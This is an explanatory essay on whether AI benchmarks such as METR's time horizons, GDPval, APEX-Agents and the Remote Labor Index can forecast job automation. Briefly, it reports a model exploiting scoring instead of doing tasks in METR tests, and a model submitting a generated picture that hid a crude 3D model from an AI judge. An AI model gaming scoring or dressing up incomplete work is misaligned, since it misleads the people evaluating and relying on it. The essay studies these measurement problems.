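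The tasks AI can't do may also share a cause. The payroll clerk's discrepancies, the unanswered emails and Ho's articles all depend partly on knowing things that nobody has written down for the AI. If developers build systems that learn on the job and remember what they learn, AI could become able to do all three at about the same time. The Epoch Capabilities Index predicts most benchmark scores from one number, which is some evidence for a general ability of this kind. An AI with enough of that ability would be a general substitute for workers, because it could learn whatever task was holding it back about as quickly as a person could. Quiroz-Gutierrez reports that even an economist who thinks most jobs are fairly safe makes an exception for such a system.

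A reader commenting on Imas's essay extends the O-ring model in the same direction. If nobody invests much in replacing a worker until only one task remains, the worker will become more and more valuable until suddenly they aren't needed. We'd therefore expect pay to rise both in jobs that are safe from automation and in jobs that are close to being fully automated.

Some expert opinion supports the other side. Schaal cites a 2018 survey in which attendees of AI conferences gave an even chance that AI could automate 90% of human tasks within 25 years, and 99% within 50. They therefore expected the step from 90% to 99% to take another 25 years, as long as reaching 90%. The survey predates modern language models, and its question covered all human work, so it is weaker evidence about any single job.

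*Data-Driven Automation* (Farboodi, Koh and Xia, 2026) reaches a similar conclusion from theory. In its model, automated tasks produce data that helps automate others. Even when the economy ends up fully automated, the share of tasks that people do shrinks slowly, as a power of time. For example, if the share were 10% after 10 years and fell in proportion to 1/*t*, it would still be 5% after 20 years and 1% after 100. The result assumes that a lack of data is what limits automation, an assumption that would be weaker for a system that learned from as few examples as people do.

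Forecasts of AI that can do any job also have a poor record. Herbert Simon, another pioneer of AI, predicted in 1965 that machines would be able to do any human work within 20 years. His error doesn't show that current forecasts are wrong, since he had no measurements of AI capability over time to extrapolate from.

### Does the old bundle of tasks matter?

A firm can make a job easier to automate by rearranging the work so that the difficult task disappears or goes to someone else. Imas gives the example of "dark warehouses" abroad, which run around the clock with very few people. A robot in an ordinary warehouse would have to deal with whatever the staff had left in the aisle, but engineers designed these buildings for machines from the start. The payroll firm could likewise require workers to clock in by phone and confirm every shift swap, which would prevent most discrepancies.

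*The Rebundling of Freelance Work in the AI Age* (Chin, Kala and colleagues, 2026) summarizes research by Garicano, Li and Wu that distinguishes jobs by how hard it is to separate their tasks. If a task is easy to separate, a firm can give it to AI and leave a narrower human job, but if the tasks are hard to separate, the whole job tends to stay with a person. Imas similarly thinks that long-haul trucking is more at risk than management consulting, because a truck driver has one main task and others already do the loading and logistics, while a consultant has at least seven or eight tasks that depend on each other.

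Early evidence suggests that the arrangement of tasks matters. Demirer and colleagues put each occupation's tasks in order and compared them with records of how people use Claude. The tasks people gave to AI were next to each other far more often than they would be by chance. Among similar tasks in different jobs, people were more likely to give AI the ones whose neighboring tasks also went to AI. When the tasks suited to AI were scattered through a job, people used AI for fewer of them. The researchers had to use a language model to order the tasks, but they found the same pattern in business processes that practitioners had ordered.

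Chin and colleagues found that AI-related projects on the freelance platform Upwork combine tasks that clients seldom requested together before generative AI. Budgets for these projects are also about 52% higher than for other projects in the same category and month. So clients are already changing which tasks they group into a job, though these new jobs are still designed for people. The study can't show what happens when a firm designs work that needs no people, because such a firm wouldn't post a job.

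### What evidence would separate the two views?

To find out whether AI will become able to do a job's last tasks at about the same time, researchers could test it on every task in an occupation and repeat the test with each new generation of models. If most tasks depend on one general ability, success rates should rise with the general score, even on the tasks AI still fails. If the bottlenecks are separate, some tasks will hardly improve while the general score climbs. Ho's three-task trial is a small step toward such a test.

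Researchers also need to test whether the list of tasks is complete. They could ask workers to write down everything their job involves before AI takes over part of it, then return a year later and count the tasks that nobody had listed. If they found few, a forecast based on the list would deserve more trust. But if each automated task revealed another that only a person could do, the list would have made the job look closer to automation than it was.

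Gans proposes testing the O-ring explanation by measuring how workers spend their time before and after a firm adopts AI, and whether they do their remaining tasks better. If the saved hours don't improve the remaining work, the focus effect is weak. He also suggests looking for vacancies in new specialist roles, which would show that firms are splitting up the old job.

Radiology could eventually provide a cleaner test. If a country allowed AI to read scans and sign the reports alone, with its maker liable for mistakes, hospitals there would no longer need radiologists for legal reasons. If they still employed as many radiologists for the same number of scans, that would be strong evidence that the rest of the job still needs a person.

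## What goes wrong when a capability benchmark is used to date job automation?

METR's time horizons can be misread as a forecast of when AI will be able to do a job. This reading assumes that if AI handles tasks of *N* hours, it can do *N* hours of anyone's job. On that assumption, AI can do a full working day once *N* reaches eight, and the trend line gives the date.

METR says on its time horizon page that an 8-hour horizon does not mean AI can automate all jobs, and gives three reasons. The people it timed knew far less about the work than an employee would. Its tasks come mostly from software and related fields. And most jobs involve working with other people and toward goals that no program can score. There is some evidence on how much each of these matters, but most of it also comes from software.

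### Eight hours for whom?

METR's testers are skilled professionals, but they come to each task as a new hire or a freelancer would. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025), which introduced the time horizon, calls what they lack "context", meaning information that experienced employees use but that isn't in the task description. For example, a program's maintainer, who looks after the code and decides which changes to accept, can guess at the cause of a bug from past bugs, knows where to look, and knows whether the organization wants a quick patch or a thorough repair.

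Kwa and colleagues measured how much context matters by giving outside contractors five problems that METR's staff had dealt with in their own software. The contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the software's maintainers. Three AI models' results on the same problems were consistent with METR's usual success curves when the length of each problem was measured by the contractors' time. At those ratios, an 8-hour horizon corresponds to 27 to 96 minutes of a maintainer's work. Five problems from one organization is a tiny sample, so the range could be quite different elsewhere.

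Context might matter less as horizons grow. Kwa and colleagues chose a month of work as the threshold for their forecast partly because new hires start to be useful after about a month. An AI that could carry out a month-long task might pick up context as an employee does. That seems plausible, but METR couldn't test it because none of its tasks in 2025 was nearly that long.

### How different are other kinds of work?

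A horizon also depends on the kind of task. In Epoch AI's example, a similar analysis of chess would have given AI systems of the early 1990s horizons of hours or even days. That would not have meant they could do a day of office work.

METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) applies the time-horizon method to nine existing benchmarks, using published scores and measured or estimated human completion times.

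| Kind of task | 50% time horizon in 2025 | Growth |
|---|---|---|
| Software, contest mathematics, science questions | 50 to 200 minutes or more | doubles every 2 to 6 months |
| Operating a computer by sight | 40 to 100 times shorter | similar |
| Driving (Tesla's system) | measured differently | doubles about every 20 months |
| Answering questions about videos | no meaningful horizon | |

The models' handicap at operating a computer may come largely from inaccurate mouse clicks. The OSWorld paper, which introduced a benchmark of short computer chores, attributed 75% of the failures it examined to such clicks. METR doubts that this is the whole explanation, because models also did badly on WebArena, where they could read a web page's underlying structure instead of relying on a screenshot.

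AI would close a 40- to 100-fold gap in about two years if its capability doubled every four months, but in 9 to 11 years if it improved at the pace of Tesla's driving system. A forecaster therefore needs to know how far behind AI is in a given kind of work and how fast it is improving there. For most kinds of work, nobody has measured either. METR points out that these benchmarks mostly leave out the key skills of management and nursing, the two most common highly paid occupations in the United States.

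### Why do exam scores mislead?

For occupations outside software, people often cite professional exams that AI has passed, such as the bar exam for lawyers or the licensing exams for doctors. Someone who passes the bar exam can usually learn to be a competent lawyer, so people naturally assume that an AI that passes it can too.

The exam works for people because its writers can assume that nearly every candidate can remember what a client asked for last week, notice that a contract is missing its last page, and ask a colleague when something looks odd. Questions about these skills would hardly help to tell candidates apart. If a share *p* of candidates get a question right, the variance of their scores on it is *p*(1 − *p*), which is 0.25 when half of them get it right and about 0.01 when 99% do. Examiners therefore ask about things people find hard to learn, such as rules of evidence or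 drug interactions.

Licensing bodies care more about a pass mark than a ranking, but they too have little reason to test skills that every candidate already has. They also don't rely on the exam alone, since new doctors must work under supervision before practicing independently.

An AI may lack abilities that examiners can safely assume people have. A model trained on a lot of legal text could answer the questions on a law exam better than most candidates and still lose track of a client's instructions. Its score is good evidence that it can answer legal questions, but weak evidence about the parts of a lawyer's job that the exam leaves out, because the link between exam scores and that other work has only been established for people.

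AI benchmarks have a related bias. According to a later METR note by one of the time horizon paper's main authors, METR staff, like most benchmark developers, mostly make tasks that models can't do yet but may manage within a year or two. A task that no model will manage for ten years is of little use for comparing models, because they all fail it, but a job may well include such a task.

### How untidy were METR's tasks?

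Kwa and colleagues tried to measure how far their tasks differ from ordinary work. They listed 16 properties that make real work harder, such as a novel situation, a limited resource, real-time coordination, or surroundings that change while the AI works. They gave each of their longer tasks one point for every property it had.

"Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks" rated tasks for "messiness" on a 16-point scale. The average score was 3.2, and no task scored above 8. The paper estimates that writing a good research paper would score between 9 and 15. Each extra point lowered the success rate by about 8 percentage points compared with what a task's length alone would predict.

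If we extended that line to a research paper, success would be roughly 47 to 96 percentage points lower than on an average task of the same length. The upper end makes little sense as a prediction, since the success rate of a model that succeeds half the time can drop by at most 50 points, but it shows how far ordinary professional work lies outside the data. The messiness score also explained only about a quarter of the remaining variation in success, and it is a crude measure of difficulty because it counts every property equally.

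### Is work that passes the tests finished?

METR scores its tasks automatically, whereas an employer usually has a person judge the work. METR's *Research Update* (2025) compares the two methods on 18 real tasks from two large open-source projects. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's code passed the human developers' own tests 38% of the time. METR's staff then reviewed 15 of its submissions by hand and judged that none could be added to the project without changes.

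Only four of those 15 had passed the tests. All four lacked adequate tests of their own, and three had missing or substandard documentation. The AI had done useful work, but METR estimated that a person would still need 26 minutes on average to repair a submission that had passed, about a third of the time the original developers had needed for the whole task.

METR (2026) repeated the comparison on a larger scale with SWE-bench Verified, which tests fixing software faults. Four maintainers reviewed 296 AI-written patches and 47 human patches that the projects had accepted years before, without being told who or what had written them. They approved only 68% of the human patches, and METR scored models relative to that figure, so a model with 34% of its patches approved would score 50%.

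Even with this allowance, the maintainers would have rejected about half of the AI patches that passed the tests. Some patches were badly written, some broke other code, and some didn't fix the fault. METR also converted the test results and the maintainers' decisions into time horizons.

| Model, in order of release | 50% horizon by automatic tests | 50% horizon by maintainers' decisions |
|---|---|---|
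| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 4 minutes | 2 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 31 minutes | 6 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4 | 35 minutes | 4 minutes |
| GPT-5 | 39 minutes | 2 minutes |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 50 minutes | 8 minutes |

For the newest model, the tests gave a horizon about seven times too long by the maintainers' standard. The gap would probably be smaller for an AI at work, because the models had only one attempt, whereas a human developer normally gets comments and tries again. METR also expects that better instructions would fix many of the faults. Both the models and the test are old by now. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes the benchmark as increasingly contaminated, meaning that models may have seen its problems during training.

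Newer models have brought a different scoring problem. METR flags attempts in which a model exploits the scoring instead of doing the task, and the result can depend on how it counts them. eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had a horizon of 11.3 hours when METR counted the flagged attempts as failures, 71 hours when it left them out, and more than 270 hours when it counted them as successes. METR considered none of the three figures robust. An employer who noticed such an attempt would presumably also count it as a failure.

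### What happened when developers used AI?

Another way to check a benchmark is to measure whether AI saves people time on their real work. The best-known trial is now mainly of historical interest because it tested the tools of early 2025. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) describes a trial with 16 developers who had worked on their projects for five years on average. The developers listed 246 tasks they already wanted to do, and the researchers randomly allowed or forbade AI on each.

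Tasks took 19% longer when the developers could use AI, with a 95% interval from 2% to 39%. The developers had expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they still believed it had saved them 20%. Economists and machine learning experts had predicted savings of nearly 40%.

The main AI models in the trial were Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and METR had measured a horizon of about an hour for 3.7 Sonnet. The tasks averaged two hours, so a forecaster relying on the benchmark would have expected the models to help at least somewhat. The missing context and the projects' high standards probably explain part of the difference. Becker and colleagues warned that their result might not apply to other settings or later models. The result is still a reason to distrust job forecasts based on how useful AI feels, since these developers were wrong about the direction of the effect.

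METR (2026) recruited ten of the original developers and 47 new ones for a follow-up that began in August 2025. This time, tasks took 18% less time with AI for the original group (interval from 38% less to 9% more) and 4% less for the new group (from 15% less to 9% more). Both intervals include zero change.

METR thinks these figures understate the benefit, because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some refused to take part, and 30 to 50% of those who did said they had left out tasks they didn't want to do without AI. One avoided tasks that would take 2 hours with AI and 20 without. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50. Some developers found it hard to record their time when they worked on something else while an AI agent was running. AI probably sped up developers by early 2026, but the trial couldn't measure by how much.

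Other methods give larger numbers, but each has a serious weakness. METR (2026) analyzed records of seven of its own technical staff using Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, and estimated that they finished the tasks they gave it 1.5 to 13 times faster. METR considers this a soft upper limit on the real gain, because people choose to use AI where it helps most. They also use it for work they would otherwise have skipped, such as a chart that would have taken a week to build by hand and may not have been worth that time. For this reason, when METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers, it asked how much more value they created with AI as well as how much time it saved.

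Anthropic reported that its staff merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021 to 2024. Kwa (2026) infers from this that AI coding agents have more than doubled the output of Anthropic's researchers. He assumes the new code is as good and concise as the old, and some of his colleagues at METR disagree with him.

Even if he is right, a researcher who produces twice as much is still doing the job. As models improve, they may also automate more of the work without speeding it up to the same degree. The METR note on misreadings points out that an AI with twice the horizon might need human help half as often, but each intervention could take longer because the AI fails in more complicated ways. To estimate the speed-up from a horizon, researchers would have to record how long people spend writing instructions, waiting, checking the results and doing the rest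 themselves.

### Does the benchmark at least get the trend right?

A forecaster can accept all these objections and still defend the trend. Suppose that real work is harder than the benchmark by a constant factor *k*, so that AI's horizon on real work is always the benchmark horizon divided by *k*. The two horizons then double at the same rate, and the real one reaches any given length later by

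delay = doubling time × log₂ *k*

The table applies this to the three factors that METR has measured.

| Difference from the benchmark | Factor *k* | Delay if horizons double every 4 months | Delay if they double every 7 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maintainers' time instead of contractors' | 5 to 18 | 9 to 17 months | 16 to 29 months |
| Maintainers' review instead of automatic tests | about 7 | 11 months | 20 months |
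| Operating a computer by sight | 40 to 100 | 21 to 27 months | 37 to 47 months |

The delays partly overlap, so they can't simply be added together. Maintainers may reject an AI's code partly because the AI doesn't know the project's habits, and missing context is already counted as a delay. If the factors stay constant, even large ones push the forecast date back by a few years at most.

A change in the growth rate shifts the forecast date much more than a change in the starting horizon. Kwa and colleagues extrapolated from o1's horizon of 39 minutes with a doubling time of 218 days, and reached a horizon of one working month after 4.8 years. Halving the starting horizon added 0.6 years to that forecast, while doubling the doubling time added 4.8 years.

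So the defense depends on whether tidy and messy tasks improve at the same rate. Some evidence suggests they do. On METR's tasks of under an hour, success rates rose by about 40 percentage points from January 2023 to 2025 in both the tidier and the messier group. Time horizons for operating a computer by sight grew about as fast as those for software. In its 2025 comparison of tests with human review, METR saw the AI make decent, if incomplete, progress on documentation and code quality, and suggested that these skills might be improving about as fast as the skills that tests measure, but from a lower level.

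But none of the tasks in the "messier" group were as messy as writing a research paper, and METR has only a few benchmarks from areas where AI's time horizon is short. AI driving has improved much more slowly. Even within software, Kwa and colleagues don't rule out a meaningfully slower trend on the full range of work needed to automate an engineer's job.

The merge study should have been a good test, because maintainers and automatic tests judged the same models on the same problems. Test scores rose 9.6 percentage points a year faster than maintainers' approval, but the difference shrank to 4.1 points, with a standard error of 12.1, when METR counted only models that had been the best at their release. The time horizons are even less informative. The horizon based on maintainers' judgments takes about ten months longer to double by the best estimate, but the interval runs from 2 months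 shorter to 158 months longer.

That interval allows very different outcomes. Suppose the benchmark horizon doubles every four months, and the horizon on work that satisfies a maintainer doubles every eight. A sevenfold gap today would grow to 56-fold in two years, so correcting for a constant factor would be badly wrong.

Parts of the benchmark's trend are based on few tasks. *How to game the METR plot*, a forum post, notes that progress in 2025 was at horizons of one to four hours, a range in which METR then had only 14 tasks. METR has since added tasks, but more tasks of the same kind can't show how fast AI is improving at other work.

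The gap may also widen. Developers train models with reinforcement learning on problems that a program can score, so models may improve fastest on the kind of task that benchmarks contain. If AI models become good judges of documentation, advice or design, developers could use their judgments as the reward instead, and performance on untidy work might catch up.

METR's researchers expect the date of wider automation to depend on how fast AI improves at the last skills it lacks, but their cross-domain data can't show whether AI will catch up or stall in the areas where it is furthest behind.

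## What do benchmarks built from paid work show about either question?

One way to address the limits of software tests is to give AI the kind of work people get paid for and have someone who knows that work judge the result. Three benchmarks come close to this. OpenAI built GDPval. Mercor, a company that hires professionals to write training and test material for AI developers, built APEX-Agents. The Center for AI Safety and Scale AI built the Remote Labor Index (RLI), the collection of freelance projects described earlier. People cite all three as measures of both how fast AI is improving and how soon it will automate jobs.

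### Three benchmarks side by side

Brand and Burnham compared the three benchmarks in February 2026. The table combines their comparison with the scores at launch and the highest scores published by November.

| | GDPval | APEX-Agents | RLI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of tasks | 1,320 | 480 | 240 |
| Kind of work | Mostly research and writing, from 44 occupations | Investment banking, management consulting, corporate law | Mostly work with visual or audio results, such as 3D models and video |
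| Source of tasks | Experts devised them | Experts devised them, then made them harder for AI | Mostly past freelance projects |
| Average time for a person | 7 hours | 2 hours | 29 hours |
| Judge | Experts compare the AI's work with a professional's | An AI checks the answer against a list of facts | Experts compare the AI's work with a professional's |
| Best score at launch | Near parity with professionals | 24% | 2.5% |
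| Best score in February 2026 | 74% | 30% | 4% |
| Best score since | 86% on public tasks, 65% on a private version | 82% | 41% |

Gemini 3 Flash's 24% comes from *APEX-Agents* (2026), the paper that introduced Mercor's benchmark. The description of GDPval's first results comes from *Remote Labor Index* (2025), by a rival team, Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues. The RLI's 41% is the record from the November ranking.

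None of the scores in the last row is strictly comparable with the one above it. The GDPval figures come from Mercor rather than OpenAI, Mercor revised APEX-Agents during the year, and the RLI's testers gave later models better tools and more time.

The length of the tasks doesn't explain why the scores differ so much. In February, AI did far better on GDPval's seven-hour tasks than on APEX-Agents' two-hour ones. In one GDPval task, the AI has to write a price quote for medical equipment and is given the client's request and a spreadsheet of prices. In one APEX-Agents task, it has to decide whether a data breach exposed personal data under European law. The relevant documents are in a file system with another client's files and laws from outside Europe, so the AI first has to work out which ones matter. One RLI project, which took the freelancer 30 hours, is to arrange "Singing in the Rain"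 for a particular set of instruments from a video of the song.

### Does parity with experts mean that AI can do the job?

GDPval's experts compare a professional's work with an AI's work on the same task, and pick the better one or declare a tie. GPT-5.2 Pro, the leader in February, won 60% of these comparisons, tied 14% and lost 26%, so the experts preferred its work more than twice as often as the professional's. Its combined rate of wins and ties was 74%. Parity would be 57%, because two equally good professionals who tied 14% of the time would each win 43%.

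GDPval tests separate tasks, so its results don't show that AI could do most of those 44 occupations by last winter. It has 30 tasks for each occupation, which at seven hours each add up to about five weeks of full-time work. But the tasks are unrelated, and each comes with everything needed to complete it. In a real job, an account manager who writes a quote in March has to remember in April what she promised, and deal with the client if the delivery is late.

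In all three benchmarks, the AI gets one request and submits one result, and it cannot ask the client for clarification. Brand and Burnham expect that if AI saturated these tests, workers would delegate more tasks and spend more time planning and checking results. They compare this with what had already happened to programmers.

Windfall Trust's *Brief #1* uses the same distinction to explain why OpenAI and the Center for AI Safety disagreed about how much remote work AI could automate. It argues that OpenAI tested detailed, self-contained tasks that need little unwritten knowledge, whereas freelance briefs leave more unsaid. This probably explains part of the disagreement, though the RLI's briefs also come with all the necessary files. The kind of output also matters, because AI has long been better at writing reports than at building 3D models, and the RLI contains much more work like 3D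 modeling.

The RLI's selection also disadvantages AI in one respect, by leaving out some of the work AI does best. Mazeika and colleagues excluded back-end development, the programming behind a website that users never see, because evaluators couldn't easily judge it in their web-based viewer. A low RLI score therefore doesn't show that AI is equally bad at all remote work, just as a high GDPval score doesn't show that AI can replace account managers.

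Epoch AI's tests on its own staff's work come closer to a real job. The tasks include graphic design and planning research projects, and the models have to find the context they need, as an employee would. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) report in *We tried to automate Epoch* that the best two models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, averaged 65% on the scoring rubric. They met about two-thirds of the requirements, which doesn't mean they finished two-thirds of the tasks.

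### Public tasks and private ones

GDPval scores may also exaggerate how good AI is at the kind of task GDPval tests. OpenAI published 220 of the tasks, so developers can train models on them or on close imitations. Mercor lists models' scores on the public benchmark next to their scores on Mercor's private extension of it.

| Model | Public tasks | Mercor's private version | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
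| Claude Fable 5 | 78.6% | 65.3% | 13.3 points |
| Claude Opus 5 | 85.6% | 62.9% | 22.7 points |
| Grok 4.6 | 86.0% | 61.8% | 24.2 points |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 84.5% | 58.9% | 25.6 points |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 85.2% | 57.8% | 27.4 points |

Fable 5 has the lowest score of the five on the public tasks and the highest on the private ones. Mercor's tasks may be harder, which would lower every score, but that alone is less likely to move a model from last to first. Some developers may have trained their models on material that resembles the public set. Mercor sells expert-made data, so it has a commercial interest in showing that public tasks are becoming less useful.

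Some GDPval tasks also get easier over time. About 5% assume a date that is now in the past. One is to analyze the energy market in the first half of 2025 as if that period had not yet begun. A model with web access can now look up what happened, so its score may rise without any gain in ability.

### How far has APEX-Agents risen?

Headline scores have risen faster on APEX-Agents than on either of the others, from 24% in January to the 82.4% that Mercor's *APEX newsletter* gives for Google's Gemini 4 Argon. These are probably scores on two different tests. Mercor announced that Gemini 3.5 Flash had taken first place with 49.6%, but Mercor's *Opus 5 tops the APEX-Agents leaderboard* later reported a new leader at 43.5%. The top score can't fall on an unchanged test, so Mercor had presumably changed the tasks, the scoring or the list of eligible models. The 82.4% probably comes from a revised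 version, APEX-Agents 1.1.

A single model's scores also vary by profession. In the ranking for Mercor's *The AI Productivity Index for Agents*, Fable 5.1 passes 65.4% of the consulting tasks and 55.7% of the banking tasks.

A result about consistency is more useful for thinking about jobs. Mercor (2026) ran models on the same task several times and found that a model might search through messy messages for a missing detail in one run but not look for it in another. GPT-6 Astra was the most consistent, passing 56.3% of the tasks in all four of its attempts. A model with an independent 70% chance of passing any task on each attempt would pass only 24% of them four times in a row (0.7^4). Astra must therefore be reliable on a large set of tasks rather than have a moderate chance of passing every task. An employer would want to know which tasks it does reliably, and a single average doesn't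 show that.

### Why the RLI's July record has two values

The RLI is the best of the three for measuring finished work, because a project counts only if human evaluators think a reasonable client would accept it. Its trend is also the most quoted. For July 2026, the Center for AI Safety and Scale Labs give a record of 15.8%, while Clark (2026), in *Import AI 464*, gives 16.1%. The Center for AI Safety's own newsletter, *AISN #76*, also gives 16.1%, so the higher figure is not a press error.

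The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs* explains the higher score, 16.1%. The testers had evaluated Fable 5 on only 218 of the 240 projects when the US government restricted access to the model. A score of 16.1% on 218 projects means 35 successes. If Fable 5 had failed all 22 remaining projects, it would have scored 14.6% (35/240), the worst case The Decoder mentions. The government later lifted the restrictions, and the lower score, 15.8%, equals 38 successes out of 240. The testers therefore most likely finished the remaining 22 projects and counted three more successes.

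The discrepancy is smaller than the 0.4 percentage points that one project adds to the score. Chance creates more uncertainty than this. If we treat the 240 projects as a random sample of similar work, the 95% interval around 15.8% runs from about 12% to 21%. At launch the record was 2.5%, or six of the 240 projects, with an interval from about 1% to 5%.

### A pass mark hides progress below it

An almost acceptable animation and an empty file both score zero on the RLI. Scale Labs' analysis of failed projects from the early agents found amateurish quality in 45.6% of them, missing or incomplete parts in 35.7%, corrupt or unusable files in 17.6%, and inconsistencies in 14.8%. Some projects failed in more than one way. A new model that always produced complete, working files but still did amateurish work would be much better than these agents, but its automation rate would be hardly any higher.

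Mazeika and colleagues anticipated this and added a second measure, an Elo score like those used in chess. Evaluators compare two AI systems' attempts at the same project and judge which is closer to success. A 400-point gap corresponds to odds of 10 to 1, and the human professional's score is fixed at 1,000. Early models could improve on this measure while their automation rates stayed close to zero.

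We can use the same scale to see how much of the RLI's recent jump comes from the pass mark. Mazeika and colleagues treat the automation rate as the chance that the AI wins or ties against the professional. A rate of *p* then puts the AI below the professional by

400 × log₁₀((1 − *p*) / *p*)

points. These are implied distances, and the ranking's actual Elo scores may differ, because they depend on comparisons between AI systems too.

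| Date | Record | Projects out of 240 | Implied distance below the professional |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | 2.5% | 6 | 636 points |
| February 2026 | 4.2% | 10 | 545 points |
| July 2026 | 15.8% | 38 | 290 points |
| November 2026 | 41.3% | 99 | 61 points |

The automation rate rose by 1.7 percentage points a month before July and by more than 6 a month after it, nearly a fourfold acceleration. On the Elo scale, the gap closed by about 43 points a month before July and 57 after it, only a third faster. Most of the apparent acceleration comes from where the pass mark lies, because the same improvement lifts many more projects over the mark when AI's typical work is just below it than when it is far below.

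The pass mark is still the right test of feasibility, because a client doesn't pay half the fee for a half-finished engagement ring design. But it measures growth poorly, and forecasters who extend pass rates in a straight line will be too low early on and too high near the top.

### The testers changed the conditions as well

The table also shows that the implied pace roughly doubled between February and July and then stayed about the same. The early part of that comparison is uncertain because the first two records differ by only four projects. The testers also changed much of how they ran the models.

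According to Brand and Burnham, the first agents had one hour for each project and little of the relevant software installed. Scale Labs gives their budget as $30 per project. Before testing Claude Opus 4.5, the team lengthened the time limit and added software. By July the agents had the 24-hour limit, larger budgets and AI critic described earlier, plus a powerful graphics processor when a project needed one. They also ran inside two programming agents, Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, with an added ability to look at the screen and click.

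Scale Labs' July ranking doesn't include any older model rerun under these conditions, so we can't tell how much of the rise from 4.2% to 15.8% came from the models. Some of it surely did, because three models with roughly the same setup in July scored 6.3%, 8.3% and 15.8%. Fable 5, the best of them, had three times the budget of the other two, but the extra money probably explains little of its lead. The Center for AI Safety says it raised the cap because Fable 5 costs more per unit of text, and it set both caps so that few projects would reach them.

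A forecast of when AI can do human jobs should count gains from better scaffolds, since an employer who wants a floor plan doesn't care whether the model or the critic deserves the credit. A forecast of model capability growth should leave those gains out. The one-hour limit is a problem for both forecasts. A patient client could probably have got more than 2.5% out of the agents of October 2025, so the systems have probably improved less since then than the record suggests.

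### When AI grades the work

Human evaluation is slow and expensive, so the Center for AI Safety tried to replace it with an AI judge. The judge opened the tested system's files and the professional's files in real applications and decided whether a client would accept the system's work. The team adjusted the judge's strictness until its overall pass rate for four earlier systems matched the human evaluators' 3.3%. They then applied it to two models that hadn't been used in the adjustment.

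| System | Human evaluators | AI judge |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier systems, used to set the judge | 3.3% | about 3% |
| GPT-5.5 | 6.25% | 17.9% |
| Opus 4.8 | 8.33% | 18.8% |

The judge passed nearly three times as much of GPT-5.5's work as it should have, and more than twice as much of Opus 4.8's. It was much better at ranking the models, and its order had a correlation of 0.90 with the human order. That would have made it fairly useful to someone who only wanted to know which model was best. But a forecaster relying on it would have concluded that the automation rate rose about sixfold in a single generation, when it actually rose by a factor of two or two and a half.

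 The overestimate appeared only with the newer models, so it makes the trend look steeper than it is.

The Center for AI Safety attributes the failure to the AI judge's weakness at using software. For one project, GPT-5.5 had to model a redesigned bathroom in 3D and render it. It submitted a crude, untextured 3D model along with an attractive picture from an image generator. An evaluator who opens the 3D file immediately sees how crude the model is, but an AI judge that can't reliably operate the program approves the work based on the picture.

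A list of requirements for each project wouldn't solve this for the RLI. Mazeika and colleagues tried that and found that a design could meet every requirement and still look unprofessional. APEX-Agents uses an AI judge with such a list. Brand and Burnham consider this reasonable because the items are mostly facts. For GDPval, OpenAI found that its automated grader agreed with experts about 5 percentage points less often than experts agreed with each other.

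### Why the RLI has no time horizon

In July, the Center for AI Safety tried to calculate a time horizon like METR's from the RLI, which records how long each project took the professional, and rejected the approach. A time horizon depends on AI failing more often as tasks take people longer, but success rates on the RLI were flat or rose slightly with length.

The method works only if success rates fall as projects get longer. If a model passes 16% of both two-hour and fifty-hour projects, there is no length at which its success rate crosses 50%.

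The likely reason is that the RLI mixes very different kinds of work. Transcribing music or playtesting a real-time game may be quick for a professional but too hard for AI, while AI can finish in minutes some digital art or coding that would take a person hours. Length might still matter among projects of one kind, but the RLI has too few successes to test that properly, only 15 to 38 per model, and the freelancers reported their own hours. The Center for AI Safety says the pattern may change as models improve.

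### Thousands of tasks, rated by workers

*Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* (Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues, 2026), a much larger study, found nearly the same thing for office-type text work. The team started from the O\*NET task list and kept the tasks on which a language model could save at least 10% of the time, by GPT-4's estimate. They wrote 12,078 concrete examples of 6,648 tasks and had five models from a pool of 41 answer each example. People with experience of the work gave more than 60,000 ratings on a scale from 1 to 9. A 7 meant a manager would accept the answer without edits as minimally sufficient, an 8 meant it was as good as an average worker's, and a 9 meant it was better than an average worker's.

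Across all the models, 60% of answers scored at least 7, about 50% scored at least 8, and 27% scored 9. Between the second quarter of 2024 and the third quarter of 2025, the share of the best models' answers that scored at least 7 rose from 60% to just over 70% on tasks that take a person an hour and a half.

The title contrasts two ways in which AI might advance. In a crashing wave, AI quickly goes from nearly always failing at tasks of a certain length to nearly always succeeding. In a rising tide, it gets somewhat better at tasks of every length at once. Mertens and colleagues found a rising tide, with the success rate dropping only about 6.6 percentage points from the average of 60% when a task was ten times as long. When they fitted the same kind of curve to METR's data, it was four times as steep.

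They checked several possible reasons for the difference. Dropping METR's shortest tasks hardly changed its slope. Errors in workers' estimates of task length could flatten the curve, but the typical estimate would have to be wrong by a factor of 5.5 to explain the whole difference. They think the kind of work matters more, since METR's tasks are mostly software and research problems with definite answers.

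These results cover only the tasks that involve text, not whole jobs. Installation, maintenance and repair has the highest success rate of any occupational group, at 69%, but that figure excludes physical work such as repairing a boiler. Every task came with all the necessary information, and the models had to answer in at most 700 words, without opening files or talking to anyone.

Mertens and colleagues project that, if the trend continues, AI will succeed on 88 to 97% of these tasks by 2030 at the minimally sufficient level, depending on task length. For work better than an average worker's, the range is 78 to 91%. They call this a fast scenario because growth in computing power may slow. The newest models in the data date from 2025, so the projection can't reflect any change of pace since then.

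### How can AI double so fast and improve so slowly?

Two growth figures in the study seem incompatible. The length of task that AI can do at a given success rate doubles every 2.7 months, faster than almost any of METR's estimates. Yet the success rate on tasks of a fixed length rises by only 8 to 10 percentage points a year.

Both follow from the equation that Mertens and colleagues fitted. It uses log-odds, the natural logarithm of the chance of success divided by the chance of failure:

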